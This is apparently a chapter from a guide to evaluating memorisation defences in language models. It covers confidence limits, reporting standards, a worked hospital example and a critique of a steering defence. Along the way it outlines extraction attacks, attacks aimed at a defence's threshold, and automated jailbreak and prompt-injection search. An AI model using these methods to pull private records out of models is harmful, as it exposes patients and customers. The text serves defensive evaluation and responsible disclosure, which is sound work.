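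A text with a low probability can still be easy to extract. The constrained beam search recovered near-verbatim copies of some passages that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed, using about as much computation as 20 samples. These passages covered 2.3% of the book. An attacker who can choose the decoding rule could do the same, so the budget should allow for the best method available, not only repeated sampling.

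Requiring near-certainty is sensible for a claim about one particular book, but it can hide a serious privacy problem. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 patient records, and an attacker has a 1% chance of extracting each one within their budget. None of the records would count as extractably memorised, but the attacker would extract about ten of them on average. For this reason, *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* lets the evaluator choose the required chance of success, and suggests a low one for personal information. Adding up the chances for all the texts gives the expected number of leaks without a cutoff.

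### When nothing comes out

If N independent attempts on a defended model all fail, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/N)

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00037% |

The 0.025 appears because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end. Some evaluators want only an upper limit and use 0.05 instead, which gives roughly 3/N for N attempts, or 0.30% for 1,000. Either value is acceptable if the evaluator says which one they used.

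To rule out extraction by an attacker with a given budget, the evaluator must either run a test with a much larger budget or use the model to calculate the probability of extraction.

The meaning of the limit depends on what the evaluator repeated. A thousand random samples for one text give a limit for that text. One attempt at each of 1,000 randomly chosen texts gives a limit on the share of texts that a single attempt can extract, but it is almost no guide to any single text. Ten attempts at each of 100 texts are not 1,000 independent trials, because attempts at the same text tend to succeed or fail together. Overlapping passages from one book are not independent either, and 1,000 runs of greedy decoding on one prompt count as one attempt.

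Zero successes are also weak evidence of how much a defence helped if the undefended model leaked little. Suppose an attack extracts 10 of 1,000 texts without the defence and none with it. The measured protection is 100%, but the confidence interval for the undefended model's extraction rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the defended model's rate could be as high as 0.37%. If the undefended rate were at the bottom of its range and the defended rate at the top, the protection would be only about 23%.

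The limit also applies only to the attack the evaluator ran. For example, a million failed attempts on GPT-4 with the divergence attack would have given a very low limit, even though fine-tuning the model allowed text to be extracted.

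## Writing an evaluation and judging someone else's

People who rely on an evaluation usually see only the final report, not the attacks that the evaluator considered but never ran, so a careful test and a careless one can look alike. A good report gives readers enough detail to tell them apart.

### What to report

Aerni and colleagues set three requirements for testing a privacy defence: measure the most exposed records, adapt the attack to the defence, and compare the result with a well-tuned DP-SGD model of similar quality. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues adds, among other things, a precise threat model and public code. For a memorisation defence, a complete report would include:

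1. The claim in one sentence, with the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.
2. Results for attacks chosen in advance and for adaptive attacks, with the number of versions, queries and working days spent on each.
3. At least one attack that nobody used while tuning the defence.
4. The same attacks, with the same effort, on the undefended model.
5. Separate results for randomly chosen texts and for the most exposed ones.
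6. Results for matched controls.
7. A graph of success against the number of attempts.
8. The loss of quality, and the results of simpler defences tuned to the same quality.
9. The code and, where possible, the defended model.
10. The results of an attempt by people outside the team.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares a final adaptive attack, which the attacker builds once the defence is complete, to a test on held-out data. The developer should therefore freeze the defence before anyone runs the withheld attack. If they change it after seeing the result, that attack has become part of the tuning, and they need a new one.

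A graph of attack success against the number of attempts lets readers apply their own threat model. One reader may worry about a curious user who tries ten times, and another about a company that can afford a million requests. The graph also shows whether success had levelled off when the evaluator stopped.

Evaluators should measure the model's quality as carefully as its leakage, because a model that produces nonsense does not leak. If the defence can refuse requests, they should also report how many ordinary requests it refuses. Simpler defences for comparison might include deduplication, stopping training earlier, and DP-SGD with little noise. The comparison is useful only if these leave the model about as good as the new defence does.

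Carlini and colleagues recommend that developers release the exact model they tested and a script that runs the whole defence with one command. The published results are harder to check with a different model, even one trained in the same way.

### A worked plan

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 discharge letters. Its engineers have invented a defence called Reword. Before each of the three training passes, another model rewrites every letter, so the wording is never the same twice. The engineers assume that a model cannot memorise a letter whose wording keeps changing. The obvious weakness is that the rewriting has to preserve some details, such as dates and patient numbers.

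The hospital wants to claim that a user who knows a patient's name and the first lines of a letter cannot use 4,000 requests to recover the patient's eight-digit number or a passage from the rest of the letter. The user sees only text. To be cautious, the evaluator assumes the user can recognise a correct answer.

**Texts and controls.** The evaluator tests 500 real letters chosen at random and 500 sets of invented letters. In each set, one invented patient's random number appears in three different letters, because patients who return often are likely to be the most exposed. The evaluator keeps another 500 real letters and 500 invented sets out of the training data as controls. A passage counts as extracted if 50 tokens of output are within five edits of any version of the letter that the model trained on. The evaluator also has the controls rewritten three times, so that they offer as many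 chances for a match as the training letters. A patient number counts as extracted only if it is exactly right. Someone guessing at random with 4,000 tries for each of 500 patients would have about a 2% chance of getting at least one number right.

The evaluation uses four attacks, each with 1,000 attempts per text. One is a fixed attack that gives the model a text's opening lines and samples continuations. A colleague who did not work on Reword designs another and keeps it secret until the engineers freeze the defence. The two adaptive attacks target the details that rewriting preserves and the patients with several letters. The evaluator may revise each adaptive attack up to ten times, using a separate set of 200 training texts and 200 controls, and must then leave it unchanged for the final test.

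The final test covers four models: one with Reword, one without a defence, one whose training stopped early, and one trained with DP-SGD. The evaluator tunes the last two until they summarise new letters as well as the Reword model does. The evaluator then makes 4,000 attempts to extract each of the 2,000 texts from each model, which produces 32 million outputs in total.

The costs below assume $3 per hour for a graphics processor (GPU), 60 tokens per output, 5,000 tokens per second and $3,000 per person per week.

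| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning the four models | 300 GPU-hours | $900 |
| Developing the adaptive attacks | 1.6 million outputs | $16 |
| Final test | 32 million outputs | $320 |
| Evaluator | 6 weeks | $18,000 |
| Two outside attackers | 2 weeks each | $12,000 |
| **Total** | | **about $31,000** |

Computing makes up about 4% of the total, so cutting the number of attempts would save very little. The outside attackers get the model's weights because this helps them find weaknesses faster, but their final attack has to work through the chat service.

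Suppose the undefended model leaks passages from 150 of the 500 real letters and 400 of the 500 patient numbers. The hospital should decide before the final test which results would support which sentence in the abstract:

| Result with Reword | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| The fixed attack finds nothing, and nobody has run the others. | "Reword stopped one common attack." |
| All four attacks find nothing. | "Four attacks, two of them designed for Reword, recovered nothing with 4,000 requests per letter." |
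| The attacks find no passages but 200 patient numbers. | "Reword stopped the copying of passages in our tests but only halved the recovery of patient numbers, from 80% to 40%." |
| Passages match for 25 real letters and for 20 of their controls. | "We found no clear difference between training letters and letters the model never saw." |
| The model that stopped training early leaks no more than Reword. | "We found no advantage over stopping training earlier." |
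| Success is still rising at 4,000 requests. | "An attacker with a larger budget would probably recover more." |

None of these results would support the claim "Reword prevents memorisation". Even if all four attacks fail on all 500 real letters, they might still succeed on up to 0.74% of such letters at the 95% confidence level, or about 147 of the 20,000. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the evaluator would need to test about 3,700 letters without any attack succeeding.

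The hospital cannot publish a model trained on real patients' letters. It could instead train a second model in the same way on invented letters alone and release that one with the code.

### Judging a steering defence

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* is a useful paper to practise on, because its appendices report many results that count against its method. The defence, gated subspace steering, adjusts the model's internal state while it generates text, without changing the weights.

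To set up the defence, the researchers compare the target model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the texts in question. For each token they calculate:

ω = log P(token, target model) − log P(token, reference model)

In a memorised sentence that gives someone's phone number, both models can predict the ordinary words, so ω is close to zero there. Only the target model can predict the digits, so ω is high. From the internal states at tokens where ω is positive, the researchers compute two directions. The probe, u, picks out states that tend to go with recitation, and the steer, v, is the direction along which to correct them. During generation, the software measures how strongly the current state h points along u. If the size of that measurement is above a threshold, the basic version of the defence changes the state to:

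h′ = h − β × (u · h) × v

The number β sets the strength of the correction. The software makes no correction below the threshold, which is meant to protect ordinary text. Some experiments use a variant that corrects only for the amount above the threshold.

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* introduced TinyMem, a set of small models for testing such defences with little compute. Steering reduced exact copying to zero in every TinyMem setting. The results for Pythia, which the researchers tested on its original training data, are more informative. They gave the models 32 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 40. This table shows four results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

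| Method | Passages reproduced | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Act, which removes parts of the network | 30.3% | 18.3 |
| Dura, which changes selected weights | 14.7% | 23.3 |
| Steering | 7.0% | 29.2 |

The model copied the least with steering, but its perplexity rose by 50%. Dura raised perplexity by 20%, and Act slightly lowered it. The table cannot show which method is best, because each one leaves the model at a different quality. A fair test would weaken the steering until the model's perplexity matched that under Dura, and then compare the copying. In an earlier steering defence, described in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), stronger steering also reduced copying but could damage the model's abilities.

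The researchers do compare methods at similar quality on two smaller fine-tuned models. They looked for the largest reduction in copying that kept at least 90% of each model's usefulness. On mathematics problems, steering reduced copying the most, by about 34% and 35%, compared with 25% for the best other method. On chat data, steering reduced copying by 48% and 51%, while the best unlearning methods reduced it by 96% and 82%.

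One table reports extraction attacks that rephrased the request or put it as an instruction, using different amounts of the original text. The researchers state that they listed only the settings in which steering helped. There are five of these, and in one of them steering lowered the success rate from 16.4% to 5.1%. The labels include "Instruction-0" and "Instruction-2", so the researchers presumably left out at least one setting. A reader cannot tell how many settings there were or whether steering raised the success rate in some of them.

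Another test allowed eight attempts on each of 145 passages:

| Measure of success | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0% | 0% |
| At least 80% of tokens overlap | 2.07% | 0% |
| At least 50% of tokens overlap | 54.48% | 0% |

As the researchers point out, the exact-copy result is not evidence of protection, because the attack already failed on the undefended model. They also calculate that zero successes in 145 passages is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.51%. The undefended model's rate in the middle row is 2.07%, or three passages, which is below that limit, so that row is not good evidence of protection either. The drop from 54% to zero in the last row is too large to be chance, but an output that shares half its tokens with the original may not reveal anything that matters.

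The paper warns that the 2.51% limit does not apply to arbitrary prompts, adaptive attacks or other sets of passages, and that the eight attempts per passage do not make 1,160 independent trials. Both points are correct, and many papers leave out such warnings.

The most worrying result is that the defence was weakest for the records that most needed it, those repeated most often in the training data. Researchers added 100 invented customer records to a fine-tuning dataset. With three copies of each record, strong steering cut the share of records the model fully revealed from 77% to 1%, but the model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 61% to 22%. With eight copies, the model still revealed 84% of the records in full and every email address. A milder setting, which steers only after two high readings in a row, preserved more accuracy but left all the eight-copy records exposed.

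In another Pythia test, steering reduced near-copies less than exact copies, as in the paper's test of outputs that were close in meaning. Exact copies fell from 46% to 9% of outputs, but near-copies fell only from 42% to 34%.

The paper does not specify which attacker the defence should stop. It cannot be someone with the weights, because they could switch the steering off, and the researchers acknowledge that the information stays in the weights. The paper includes no attack designed around the threshold, although its data suggest where to start. With a threshold meant to trigger on 10% of tokens, steering triggered on 12.7% of tokens in chat instructions but only 3.8% in answers full of numbers. If the same happens with phone numbers and account codes, the defence may often fail to act on them. The paper also lacks a DP-SGD baseline, extraction attacks on matched controls, and results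 from outside attackers.

The evidence mostly supports the abstract's fairly modest claim that steering suppresses memorisation about as well as strong alternatives, with a good balance of quality "in several settings". The claim that it needs 10 to 100 times less computing than some rivals is less well supported, because the paper measures only inference time and leaves out the one-time setup. A company could not use these results to claim that steering protects customer records.

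Gaps in an evaluation do not prove that a defence is useless. Tramèr and colleagues made this point about the thirteen defences they defeated, some of which might still improve a model in another form. Steering could be a useful addition to a hosted model, but someone would have to attack it properly to find out.

### Warning signs and careful wording

A reader with ten minutes can check for some common problems:

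- The attack extracts almost nothing from the undefended model.
- The report gives a percentage reduction without the rates before and after.
- It counts only exact copies, or only one greedy attempt per text.
- The developers tuned and tested the defence with the same attack.
- The "adaptive" attack is an existing method with its default settings.
- A table shows only some of the settings that the researchers tried.
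- The report says that no attack succeeded but not how many attempts there were.
- The rival methods leave the model much better or much worse than the new defence does.
- There are no results for texts outside the training data.

Any one of these may have a good explanation. For example, an exact-match test is reasonable for a password, because a nearly correct password is no use to the attacker. A reader who finds several should treat the headline result as an upper estimate of the protection.

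The wording of a claim should match the evidence:

| Evidence | Reasonable wording | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed attack extracts less with the defence. | "Reduces extraction under this attack" | "Resists extraction" |
| The developers' own adaptive attacks fail. | "Withstood the attacks we designed, at these budgets" | "Secure against adaptive attacks" |
| Outside attackers also fail. | "Withstood outside testing at this budget" | "Extraction is impossible" |
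| An attack extracts some texts. | "At least this many texts can be extracted" | "Only these texts can be extracted" |
| Membership inference does no better than chance. | "This attack could not identify the training texts" | "The model memorised nothing" |
| The developers prove a differential privacy guarantee. | "Limits what any attack can learn about one record" | "Protects everyone in the data" |

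### Cost, standardisation and skill

Developers have practical reasons for avoiding adaptive tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that large-scale testing by people is expensive and that attackers vary in skill. Their study of twelve language-model defences used several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 participants. Few academic groups could repeat that for every new method.

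The plan for Reword is much smaller. A developer who lacks the resources for even that plan can run a fixed attack and make a narrower claim.

Adaptive testing is also hard to standardise. Nasr and colleagues found no common procedure for the twelve defences, so they followed each original evaluation and warned that the scores were not comparable. A shared list of attacks would make comparison easier, but developers would soon tune their defences to it.

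One solution is to standardise how evaluators search for attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) does this for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack an AI agent. It generates new attacks for each defence. On an agent built with GPT-4o-mini, five defences almost completely stopped the benchmark's fixed attacks, but *AutoDojo* found attacks that worked against four of the five.

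A standard search can also be too weak. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, tried *AutoDojo* with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that it did little better than the original attacks. The paper left this result out of its adaptive tests and explained that the attack put too little pressure on the defence. Reporting the result as a successful defence against an adaptive attack would have been misleading.

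The objection about skill is the hardest to answer, because a failed attack may mean only that the attacker was not very good. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues thought that adaptive attacks could not be automated. Early tests of AI agents partly supported this view. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an agent that broke 75% of the image defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones.

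Agents did better in *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026), where they proposed a way to score texts, wrote the code, tested it and learned from the result. With a limit of 100 designs and two hours per search, the system usually beat the best attack designed by people. For a small Pythia model and a set of scientific papers, it raised the AUC from 0.547 to 0.730 on texts it had not used in the search. The best attacks on scientific papers used the number of edits between the output and the original, while the best on computer code looked for rare sequences. *AutoMIA* (2026) describes a separate system with the same name, in which agents also choose and refine their own attacks.

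In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to models' weights developed new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods in tests of jailbreaking and prompt injection. The paper argues that automated research of this kind should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

This is a sensible minimum for memorisation defences too, though none of these studies attacked one. An automated attacker is cheap to run, other people can rerun it, and it has no stake in the defence. The *APEX* developers' experience suggests that human attackers are still needed. The result also depends on the agent's model. Tran and colleagues found a stronger attack when they switched to a better model. A report should therefore state the model, its instructions and its budget, and the developer should repeat the test as models improve.

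Automated attackers also make careful scoring more important, because they will exploit any flaw that raises their score. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests on photographs, the best automated attack had an AUC of 0.770. A classifier that used only the photographs, not the target model, scored 0.944. The training photographs evidently looked different from the others, so the attack's score may have had little to do with memorisation. Matched controls would have prevented this. An evaluator should also check successful attacks by hand, as both Tran and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues did.

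### Telling the developer before publishing

An evaluator who extracts text from a system that people are using should tell its developer before publishing the method. Ahmed and colleagues gave the companies 90 days' notice, following a convention from software security. A waiting period does little good for a research defence that nobody has deployed, but its developers should still have a chance to check that the evaluator ran it correctly.

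According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), Google and Meta both had programmes that accepted reports of training-data extraction, but Google's excluded jailbreaks. Extraction from a chatbot sometimes requires a jailbreak, so it could be unclear whether Google's programme would accept such a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks.

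Researchers may also fear legal action, since extraction can break a service's terms of service. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard agreement to address this. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that organisations adopting it promise not to sue good-faith researchers, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. The agreement covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls, so an evaluator should check before starting whether the company has adopted it.

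Waiting 90 days before publishing an attack works less well for memorised text than for most software flaws, because the developer may have time to block the reported attack but not to remove the text. The evaluator should therefore assume that the method may still work after publication. They can report how many phone numbers or medical details they extracted without printing any of them, and give the full outputs only to the developer.
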